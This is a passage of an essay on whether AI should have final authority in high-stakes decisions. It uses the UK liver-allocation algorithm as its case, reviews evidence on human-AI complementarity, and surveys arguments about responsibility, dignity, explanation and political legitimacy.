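# Should AI Have the Final Say in High-Stakes Decisions? Ethical and Political Objections and the Evidence on Human-AI Performance

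## Final authority and the complementarity test

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people. A computer system estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or how long a patient will live with and without an operation, and a person may or may not look at the estimate before the decision takes effect. Some of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning they can seriously affect a person's life, health, liberty or livelihood. Whether AI should have the final say in them is partly a moral and political question and partly a question about results. People who argue about it often mix the two. The terms needed to separate them are easiest to learn from a case where an algorithm already does much of the deciding.

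### One liver, four arrangements

When a donor dies in a British hospital, many people on the waiting list may match the liver. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used an algorithm to choose among them. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as placing each organ with the patient most likely to benefit from it. The algorithm computes a Transplant Benefit Score for every adult on the main list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the calculation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The algorithm uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to predict the patient's survival over five years with this liver and without a transplant, then subtracts the second from the first. The patient with the highest score in the country gets the offer. The models are fairly traditional regressions,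 which some might not call AI, but the label doesn't change who decides.

The same score could sit inside four different arrangements:

1. AI advises and a human decides. Doctors see the ranking, then give the liver to whichever patient they think should have it.
2. AI decides and a human may veto. The top-ranked patient gets the liver unless a doctor stops it.
3. AI decides and a human reviews on appeal. The ranking takes effect, and a person looks at it again only if a patient or her doctor challenges it.
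4. AI decides alone. The ranking takes effect and nobody can challenge it.

Real schemes mix these. According to the patient charity British Liver Trust, a transplant goes ahead only if doctors are satisfied that the liver suits the patient and is good enough, which gives them a veto. But if they refuse, the liver goes to the next patient on the list, and they cannot redirect it to somebody they think needs it more. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation which reported that physicians could not override the ranking and patients could not appeal it, so the AI alone determined the order of patients.

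That covers only about half of donor livers, those from people who died of a brain injury. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre gets the liver and its doctors pick the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a 2025 statement from a charity for people with a chronic liver disease, calls the centre-based route a lifeline for some of its patients because it let clinicians help people whom the national score served badly.

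A draft official review of the scheme in 2025 recommended an appeals process for patients' priority. At the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and implementation would follow. American transplant programmes already have a similar process, set out in OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. A programme that thinks a calculated score understates a patient's urgency can ask a national board for an exception.

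Nobody can undo a transplant, so an appeal has to concern a patient's score before the next organ arrives. An appeals process also reviews only the cases that somebody brings. Since 2011, a UK panel has heard appeals on a different question, whether patients outside the standard criteria may join the waiting list. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, of which the panel approved 128. The success rate was very high, but there were very few appeals, and the figures don't show how many people had a good case and never appealed. PSC Support argues that patients need to be able to see and understand their own score before any appeals process can work, which seems right.

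In the fourth arrangement, "alone" means that no human decides the individual case. People still write the rules. The NHS considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain most from one, and it chose the last option. Senior NHS staff can change the scheme, but no human decides which patient gets a particular liver.

### Authority and information

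*Final authority* is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. Supplying information for the decision, however good, does not amount to final authority. Under the advisory arrangement, a doctor who followed the score nearly every time would still hold final authority, because no decision takes effect until she approves it.

Either a human or an AI can contribute to a decision that the other makes. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lays out a scale of twenty ways to divide a task, ten with a human decision-maker and an AI contributor and ten with the roles reversed. If a doctor examines a patient and enters the findings into a system whose ranking is final, the doctor has contributed to the decision without making it. Evidence in favour of human involvement is therefore not automatically evidence in favour of human authority.

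A veto falls somewhere in between. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) ties final authority to people keeping the ability "to reject or alter AI outputs". The liver doctors can reject the algorithm's choice but not alter it. If they stay silent, the choice takes effect, and if they object, the same algorithm's next choice replaces it. In some settings, final authority is hard to assign at all. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) found roughly equal authority between driver and system in studies of partly automated cars, where control passes back and forth. Organ allocation is simpler because a single decision takes effect at a particular moment.

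Someone with the official right to make a decision may also not control what gets decided. Economists call the official right formal authority and the effective control real authority, and *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to workplaces that use AI. A doctor who has thirty seconds to consider a score, and doesn't know where it came from, has formal authority. Whether she also has real authority depends on whether her judgement ever changes the outcome.

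### Two kinds of reason for keeping a human

Suppose a patient has got much worse since her last blood test, and her doctor knows this but the algorithm does not. This is a reason to let the doctor step in, but it is *performance-dependent*, meaning it holds only if human involvement improves the decisions. If doctors who depart from the algorithm's ranking save fewer lives overall than following it would, the reason fails, however sure any particular doctor felt at the time.

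A *performance-independent* reason would hold even if the AI alone decided more accurately. The *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. Even if her score was exactly right, many people would still think that somebody owed her a hearing, and an answer from a person who could be held to it. Because that view is about how she should be treated, evidence of the score's accuracy cannot refute it.

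Objections to automated decisions have long mixed the two kinds. In December 1977 the French parliament adopted what became the data-protection law of 1978. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's conduct. Administrative and private bodies were barred only from making such a profile the *sole* basis for their decision, so an official could still take it as advice.

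The weaker rule lasted longer. *From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) traces it from the French law through the European Union's 1995 data directive to the current EU data-protection regulation, which refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Shany calls the result an emerging right to a human decision and notes that it takes the form of a ban, a right to opt out or a right of appeal.

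Shany also lists the moral concerns that lawmakers have raised in its favour, which differ in how far they depend on the algorithm's performance. The fear that algorithms discriminate largely depends on it, because if an algorithm treated groups more evenly than the officials it replaced, the objection would count against the officials. The complaint that people cannot take part in decisions about themselves would remain however much the algorithm improved. Accountability could be either kind of concern. One might want an answerable official because answerable officials make fewer mistakes, or because anyone who exercises power over others ought to answer for it, and only the first reason depends on performance.

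### The test

For performance-dependent reasons there is a fairly clean test. The name *complementary team performance* comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a paper for the 2021 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. A human and an AI achieve *complementarity* when together they perform better than the human alone and better than the AI alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, write the condition as an inequality:

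$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\ L_{\text{AI}})$$

Each *L* is a loss, the average error over the same set of cases. To show complementarity, the team must have a lower average error than both the human alone and the AI alone. Some researchers call this synergy.

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the condition with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only 5. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would make 5 errors. It might make fewer if the two compared notes and reached an answer neither had started with (a doctor who suspects one disease and a model that detects none might jointly arrive at a third possibility). The hypothetical team makes 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone, so it passes, though in principle it could have removed all 13. With 14 errors it would have failed, despite still doing better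 than the human alone.

That last possibility has its own name. *Augmentation* means that a human with AI performs better than the human alone, whether or not the AI alone would do better still. "Doctors do better with AI" is a statement about augmentation. It compares two things, and the complementarity test needs three. Bansal and colleagues went back through earlier studies in which AI advice with explanations had improved people's accuracy, and put in the missing column:

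| Task | Measure | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting income category | Accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen | AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Estimating house prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

In every row, people did better with the AI's advice than without it but worse than the AI alone, so the results show augmentation but not complementarity. People improved because the advice was better than their own judgment, and they would have improved more by always following it.

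Human-AI teams can pass the test, though. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which leaves more room for each to catch the other's mistakes. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. The researchers had chosen the cases to make the people and the AI nearly equal in accuracy, so the result shows that complementarity is possible but provides little evidence of how often it occurs. Hemmer and colleagues report that in the vast majority of studies, the team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of controlled experiments examined this pattern in detail.

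The accuracy of an AI working alone cannot replace the complementarity test either. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a 2026 study in which AI agents played the members of a committee that decides who joins the liver transplant waiting list. The agents correctly identified patients who should not receive a transplant 98% of the time. Deciding whether to keep the human committee would also require its error rates with and without the AI's help, on the same patients.

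### What follows from each result

If the human-AI team outperforms the AI alone, that is a performance reason to involve humans, but not yet a reason to give them final authority. In the experiments Bansal and colleagues discuss, the human makes the final decision, so the team's score measures how well the advisory arrangement performs. A system that took the doctor's observations as input and made the final decision itself might do better, worse or equally well, and only a direct comparison could show which.

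One argument concerns authority in particular. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation whose staff must put effort into finding out which choice is best. In the model, an organisation that needs this effort is more likely to leave the decision with the human, even where the AI's choice would be closer to what the organisation wants. This reason still depends on performance, since the effort is worth encouraging only if it produces something. But a short experiment with ready-made cases could easily miss the damage, which would come later, as people stopped putting in the effort.

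If the AI alone wins, the case for a human must rest on other reasons, and keeping one has a cost in worse decisions. The fake-review figures give a sense of the size this can reach. Out of 1,000 reviews the AI would misjudge 130 and the human with the AI's help 254. Nothing much hangs on a fake review, and the participants were online crowd workers, not specialists. With livers, the extra errors would be people who died and need not have. That may be a price worth paying for something else, but someone who defends the human on performance-independent grounds has to be willing to name it. (If the human alone wins, the AI is doing harm and should go, at least until it improves.)

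Neither result settles the ethical question. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes several limits of the test. It is relative, so a human and an AI that both perform badly can pass by doing slightly better together. An average gain can hide worse errors for some group of patients. The test also leaves out the time and effort the gain requires, which matters when an organ has to reach a hospital quickly. Finally, errors can only be counted if there is a standard for correct answers. For livers, that means somebody has already chosen whether to favour the sickest patient, the one who would live longest or the one who would gain most. The British Liver Trust notes that each goal would pick a different person. A team of doctors and software could pass the test on the third goal and still give livers to the wrong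 people if the right goal was the first.

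## Arguments from what is owed to the person affected

Even if the liver algorithm picked the right patient every time, someone it passed over might still want a person to answer for the decision, an explanation of it, or the sense that somebody had thought about her. Philosophers have based an argument on each of these wishes.

Writers who favour machines have a general reply to all of these arguments, which is that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this the Better Decision Argument. If it is correct, every reason for keeping a human is performance-dependent, and counting errors is enough to settle the question. Defenders of human decisions therefore have to show that a person could have a fair complaint about a correct decision, and explain what would satisfy it. Some complaints might require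 a human to have the final say, while others might require only a human who answers for the results or hears appeals.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave the *responsibility gap* its name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
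2. When a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control over what it does.
3. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom others can fairly hold responsible.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the manual how it will behave, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within those limits. If a candle burns the house down, its owner is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that machine learning undermines this division of responsibility, because the machine's behaviour comes to depend on the inputs it receives after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will fall in the long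 run, but it could not have predicted this particular wait.

His medical example is closer to the decisions at issue here. A system examines lung biopsies in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which leads to more false alarms, and one day it tells a healthy patient that she has cancer. Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he rejects this because the system is meant to serve places without an expert. His reason holds for a remote clinic but not for a large hospital, which may have several pathologists.

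Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and wanted morality and law to adapt. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concludes instead that it would be unethical to use weapons that make their own choices. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. If the aircraft really makes its own choices, neither its designers nor the officer who sent it out chose this attack, and blaming the aircraft would mean very little. Sparrow argues that armies may use only means of fighting that normally leave somebody responsible for each death. To do less is to treat the enemy "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead have a claim to know who was responsible and why.

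Sparrow's point about respect carries over to hospitals quite well. If a patient dies while waiting for a liver, her family also has a claim to know who was responsible and why. But his point that nobody is responsible fits the liver score poorly, because he has in mind machines with something like beliefs, desires and values. He says that weapons which only steer themselves towards a target raise no new ethical questions, and the liver score is much more like those. Its formula stays the same until NHS staff change it, and they can inspect every part of it. Neural networks are a harder case because their makers can test them but cannot read off what they have learned, which is stored as a mass of numerical weights.

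Even there, institutions can do a lot to close the gap in advance. A hospital can't predict each error a diagnostic system will make, but it chooses whether to use the system and can find out beforehand roughly how often it errs. The hospital could agree to answer for those errors, much as an employer answers for its staff. Sparrow's wording allows for this, since he asks that someone either accept responsibility for a death or be a person whom others could hold responsible.

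Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe how the arrangement can go wrong. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions about its use. The commanders accept that job but overestimate what the weapon can do. As a result, no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it. The remedy is to ensure that at least one person understands the machine's limits and knows she will have to answer for what it does.

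Matthias himself later emphasized institutions, telling *The Irish Times* in 2023 that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This complaint is about power, and it would apply even to a company whose machines were perfectly predictable.

Even if the hospital is held responsible and its insurer pays, the family may still have nobody to blame. The same is true of many accidents that involve no AI, and as Matthias notes, societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance.

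The objection about responsibility mostly doesn't depend on how well the system performs, since even a very accurate system will make some errors and somebody should answer for them. (Sparrow adds a reason that does depend on results, because wars would go worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes.) But the objection supports having an answerable human, who need not be the one deciding. The officials who answer for the liver score, for example, don't have to choose each recipient. Putting a human at the end of the process just to have someone to blame could make matters worse. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) counts it as part of the problem when people have to take responsibility for things they could not control, which is a real risk for staff who sign off on a machine's output.

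### Deciding for the right reasons

If a soldier in a just war killed only legitimate targets, but did so because he hated their race, most people would think something was morally wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use cases like this to argue against autonomous weapons. They argue that whoever makes life-and-death decisions should make them for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do this because it lacks the attitudes involved in treating something as a reason. They conclude that there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it would pick exactly the same targets as a conscientious soldier.

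They also compare the machine to a sociopath who obeys the rules of war without being moved by the moral reasons behind them. Armies inevitably let in a few sociopaths by mistake, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight would be wrong.

The same paper also objects that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. Unlike the objection about reasons, this one depends on the machine making mistakes. It also looks weaker than it did in 2015, because the leading systems now learn from vast numbers of human examples and nobody has to write the rules down.

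Outside war, one can reply that a person who needs a kidney mainly wants it to go to the right patient. Suppose a committee of conscientious doctors misjudges one case in ten and a program one in twenty. If the committee wrongly turns her down, its good motives will be little comfort. Before anyone knew which cases would go wrong, she would have had good reason to prefer the program, as long as its errors didn't fall mostly on people like her.

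Purves and colleagues can accept much of this. They claim only that there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, and they allow that it could be outweighed if a machine made far fewer mistakes. The reason applies however well the machine performs, but it isn't absolute, so someone could accept the argument in full and still let the program allocate kidneys.

A decision made by software may also have moral reasons behind it. When the NHS decided to give livers to the patients who would gain most, people weighed moral considerations against one another and settled on a rule. If a clerk applied that rule by hand without thinking about those considerations, few people would say that he had wronged the patients. Allocation software is in much the same position. A weapon that selects its own targets is different, because choices arise on the battlefield that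 nobody settled beforehand.

For anyone the argument persuades, an appeals panel is not enough, because the panel acts for reasons only in the cases it hears and the machine decides the rest. A human would have to decide every case on its merits. A doctor who approves the machine's choice because her shift is ending is not acting for the right reasons either.

### Dignity and being a data point

People who object to automated decisions often say that the machine would treat them as a data point. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, *Catholic World News* reported. Philosophers who make the objection usually appeal to dignity. Tamez and Symons write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that recent debates have tended to connect dignity with the intrinsic value of each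 human person.

One of the fullest versions comes from Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She is thinking of cases such as a life sentence, or an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment that would save someone's life. Her argument goes like this:

1. People owe one another *recognition respect*, the kind of respect that is due to everyone simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, showing that respect means that somebody must "bear the moral weight" of it. A person has to endorse the decision as right for this individual, and appreciate what it will mean for her.
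3. An AI system cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to AI fails to respect the person, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

Susienka concentrates on judges and doctors because they already have duties to particular defendants and patients. A judge who reads out a sentence calculated by software, without making the judgement her own, is only reporting it. Susienka rejects the defence that a court run entirely by AI would at least treat everybody as equals, because treating people the same falls short of recognising them. She also responds to the objection that she simply assumes machines cannot be moral agents of the right kind. Even if they could be, she says, it would remain doubtful whether people should hand their duties to something that lacks a doctor's relationship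 to her patient.

But human bureaucracies also process people by rule. A benefits officer with many claims to process may refuse one in two minutes without considering how the refusal will affect the claimant. The NHS staff who told Sarah Meredith that she would not understand her own score showed her very little recognition. If respect requires the decider to appreciate what is at stake, many human decisions fail as badly as an algorithm's. The benefits officer would meet a weaker standard that required only the ability to appreciate the stakes, but it is hard to see what the claimant gains from an ability the officer didn't use.

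A defender of the argument could answer that the claimant can at least appeal to the officer's conscience, and that this sometimes works. That seems true, but then the value of having a human decide depends on how often officers respond and how often they respond badly, which is a question about performance.

Susienka's own position does not depend on how well the machine performs, and it makes the strongest demand so far for a human to have the last word. An official who answers for mistakes would not satisfy it, because the complaint arises even when there has been no mistake. She is also doubtful about giving a human the power to override the machine, because she thinks people in that position would face strong pressure to go along with the output and would feel less responsible for the result. The Pope's statement is compatible with a weaker requirement, since a person can oversee a system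 without making each decision.

Her conclusion is more flexible than the argument might suggest. Someone who has suffered biased treatment in the courts might prefer an AI judge, and Susienka would not stop her from having one. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, provided that people are honest about what they are giving up. So she ends with a right to a human decision in at least some cases, which a person could decline to use, and leaves it to public debate to say which cases those are. (She thinks that officials and citizens who stop making hard decisions lose something too, but that is a loss to them and not to the person affected.)

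### Judging the individual case

Part of the complaint about being treated as a data point is that an algorithm might judge Susienka by her postcode or by what her parents did, when she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns calls this ideal *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

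One argument holds that individual justice needs human judgement somewhere in the process, because it requires attention to whatever matters in the case, including facts that nobody thought of in advance, while a statistical model can only apply patterns from other cases. For example, a model that predicts whether people will come back for trial may rate a defendant a high risk because he missed three court dates, even though he missed them because he was in hospital. A judge who reads the hospital's letter can see that the absences are almost no evidence of whether he would run away.

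Susienka goes further and claims that probabilities give us no information about any individual case. That can't be right as stated, because a doctor who believed it could never use survival statistics to advise a patient. The judge also generalises, since she knows from what she has learned about other people that someone in hospital can't come to court. But she can also notice when the usual generalisation does not fit and look for a better one.

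It is also not clear that only humans can do this. The liver score uses only the items on its fixed list, but an AI system that reads the whole case file would also read the hospital's letter. It might still misunderstand the letter, but that would be an objection to how well it reads. Discretion also means that two defendants with the same history may get different results from different judges, which each of them might reasonably call unfair.

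Why one values individual justice determines whether the argument for it depends on performance. If a judge should look at the case because she will catch what the model missed, the argument holds only if judges catch such cases more often than they introduce new errors, which is a question for field evidence. In that version, an appeal could be enough if the reviewer had the power to change the result, since the defendant could produce his letter there. A veto like the liver doctors' would not always be enough, because it can't help a patient whom the score wrongly ranked too low.

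Another version of the argument holds that the defendant has a claim to individual consideration even when it will not change the outcome. This claim applies however well the AI performs. It requires a human to look at every case before the decision takes effect, so a right of appeal does not satisfy it. Criminal trials are already normally expected to meet this requirement. For an agency that handles millions of benefit claims, meeting it would be extremely expensive, and hurried officials might give each claimant attention that barely counts as consideration.

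### An explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve its schools and introduced IMPACT, a model for rating teachers. The city used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh compares their position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes through arrest and execution without ever learning the charge. Her argument, in *The Right to Explanation*, has the following steps:

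1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, if nothing else would guard it as well, and if the cost is tolerable.
2. Anyone who is subject to a powerful institution that she cannot avoid has a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*.
3. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, explanations are necessary to protect it, and institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
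4. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to tell decision-makers what you care about when they write the rules, to plan your life to meet those rules, and to hold someone to account when the rules are misapplied. Without an explanation, a person can only guess at what the rules are.

Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of unfairness might suffice instead. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. That was enough evidence for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, but most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had grounds for one. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thought the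 test was relevant.

She has a fairly modest explanation in mind. An institution owes people a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, and general information about how to get a better outcome, but it need not reveal every step that led to a particular result. An Australian case shows how much people can do with such general information. The government used an algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly throughout the year. People with seasonal work therefore received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge the demands without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

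The usual reply is that human deciders are often opaque too. A manager may not know why he disliked a candidate, or may know and lie about it. This reply is quite strong against the argument that machines should be excluded because their decisions can't be explained. It is much weaker against Vredenburgh, because she agrees with it. Kafka was writing about officials, and she applies the right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. She thinks explanations can be easier to produce for algorithms, since computer scientists have developed techniques for producing them. One is to build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that its outputs match those of the complicated one.

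She therefore distinguishes decisions that people can understand from those they cannot, and both humans and machines make decisions of each kind. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people have a right to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. This could rule out a very accurate model, so the right she defends does not depend on performance, although explanations also help people get errors corrected.

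Vredenburgh's argument requires that people have somebody who can help them understand a decision and a way to challenge it, but it does not require a human to have the last word. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign. Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide experts and advocates free of charge. She allows that AI systems could sometimes fill these roles when an institution is handing out benefits and the stakes of each decision are lower, which would give human staff more time to help people through appeals.

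She also insists that people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether they should appeal. PSC Support made nearly the same point about liver scores. Bhorat's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* mentions a British proposal that would partly address the problem by creating a dedicated ombudsman to hear challenges to automated decisions on matters from credit scoring to healthcare. The need for an explanation does not by itself show that a human must hear the appeal. Showing that would require one of the other arguments, or evidence that humans are better at hearing appeals.

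### Decisions to keep from machines altogether

In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) argues that before asking how much human involvement a decision needs, people should work out which kinds of output a machine ought to produce at all. He would rule out evaluations. A machine may produce a description, such as "This patient has a 70% chance of living for five years", but not an evaluation, such as "This patient deserves the liver". In a 2023 talk on the same theme, his examples of decisions that people have been passing to machines included loan applications and criminal sentencing.

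Robbins argues that nobody can test how well a machine evaluates, because there is nothing to check its answers against. He also argues that evaluating takes moral agency, which machines lack, and that a machine that evaluated could change people's values, since it would be settling which facts make somebody a good employee or a bad risk. He adds that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide. If these claims are true, people should use machines only to describe and should do the evaluating themselves.

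The last claim needs some updating, because current language models will produce considerations in support of almost anything, although these may not be the ones that led to the answer. If the claim about testing is right, nobody can run the complementarity test on evaluative decisions, and neither side can appeal to performance. But that claim applies equally to people. A parole board's view of what a prisoner deserves is just as hard to check, and nobody concludes that parole boards should stop forming one. The case against machines has to come from the claims about agency and values, which would hold however impressive the machine's answers were.

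An opposing view is that machines could learn their evaluations from people. DeVita's *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* describes a proposal by the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg that uses kidney allocation as its example. They would survey people about which patient features should count. Medical compatibility, age and time on the waiting list seem relevant, while race and religion do not, and people disagree about a history of alcohol abuse or violent crime. Designers would then correct the survey data for bias and train a system to combine these moral judgements with the medical facts.

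DeVita doubts that this would work, because he thinks moral knowledge comes from living among other people and can't come from a record of their choices. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, similarly argues that trying to build ethics into machines rests on a misunderstanding of what ethics is. A simpler worry is that a system trained in this way only predicts what people would say. Somebody still has to decide whether the majority's view about patients with a history of alcohol abuse is a good basis for refusing them a kidney.

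If a machine should not evaluate, a human must have the last word on every evaluative decision. An appeals process or an answerable official would come too late, since the machine should never have produced the output. How many decisions this rules out depends on which steps count as evaluation. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, suggests that once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back. The liver scheme resembles the first part of this proposal. People chose the goal, which was the evaluative step, and the algorithm calculates which patient fits it best. If that division of labour is acceptable, AI could have the final say over many individual decisions without making the value judgements behind them. It would then matter a great deal who chose the rules and whether they could justify them to the people subject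 to them.

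## Arguments from political authority and legitimacy

*Legitimacy* is the moral standing to make decisions that bind others, and it is separate from how good those decisions are. A neighbour who calculated people's taxes more accurately than the tax office would still not have the tax office's right to collect them. For AI, the question is whether accuracy could ever give a machine this standing and, if not, whether anything else could.

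### Authority as a service

The best case for AI authority comes from a theory about human governments. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is roughly that an authority has a claim to obedience when following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority and finds three conditions in it. The *normal justification* condition requires that people act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's directives than if they don't. The *dependence* condition requires the authority to base its directives on an attempt to weigh those reasons. The *independence* condition limits authority to matters where acting correctly matters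 more than deciding for oneself.

Suppose a doctor must choose who gets a liver and has good reason to choose the patient who would gain most. On her own she identifies that patient in six cases out of ten, while an AI identifies that patient in eight. Under Raz's normal justification condition, she should follow the AI's choice even when she disagrees, unless she can tell which of her disagreements are sound. On Raz's account, a directive replaces her own weighing of the case, so if she followed the AI only when it seemed right to her, she would be treating it as an adviser. The theory therefore seems to support final authority for any machine that is accurate enough.

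Raz's account justifies the AI's authority more convincingly for the doctor than for the patient. The AI helps the doctor choose well, but a patient it passes over has no choice to make. A follower of Raz could reply that the patient also has reasons to act on, such as a reason not to bribe her way up the list, and that she acts on them better if she accepts the ranking. That may be true, but it is a roundabout explanation of why a machine may decide whether she lives.

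Raz limits his theory with the independence condition. Kirby traces this condition to the value of autonomy, since people partly create their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. A patient with advanced cancer might have to choose between a treatment that gives her more time and one that leaves her well enough to travel. An AI trained on thousands of patients' experiences could perhaps predict which she would be happier with, but there would still be good reason to let her choose, even if she chose wrongly.

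Raz's limit protects people's decisions about their own lives, but a judge who sets bail is deciding about someone else's, and the defendant doesn't get to choose whether a judge or a machine does it. To defend human judges by extending this limit, one would have to argue that a whole community can have reason to decide some things for itself, even when an expert would decide them better. Much of the opposition to AI authority rests on an idea like this. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot account for this idea, because the authority of a democratic decision does not come entirely from how sound such decisions tend to be.

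Raz also held that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People can't reliably do better by obeying an authority unless they can reliably tell whether it deserves obedience. For an AI, this seems to require a public record of success more than an explanation of each decision, much as people trust a thermometer without knowing the physics. Sarah Meredith, who discovered by accident that the liver score existed, had neither a record nor an explanation. Kirby shows that Raz's writings support both views on whether people must believe that an authority meets his conditions. If they don't have to, an accurate AI could have authority over people who sensibly distrust it.

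### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*, and replies to it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It makes sense to defer to a doctor, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not her expertise. A writer on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a sister-in-law who is a dietitian. She knows better than the writer what the writer should eat, but she has no right to impose a diet.

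Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs some other basis for its authority. He proposes that political power needs a justification acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Mistaken views often qualify, but crazy or vicious ones, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, do not. Even if the Pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so governments could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing them. Likewise, an AI's superior judgment would not justify putting it in charge if reasonable citizens doubted that its judgment was superior.

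Estlund had in mind human experts on political questions, which reasonable people may dispute forever. By contrast, researchers can check a model's predictions of how long transplant patients will live against what happened. If the model had a long and public record of success, rejecting that record might be unreasonable. But nobody can check in that way whether livers ought to go to the patients who would gain most. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that chooses a society's goals, but rather weak against one that predicts how to reach a goal people have already accepted.

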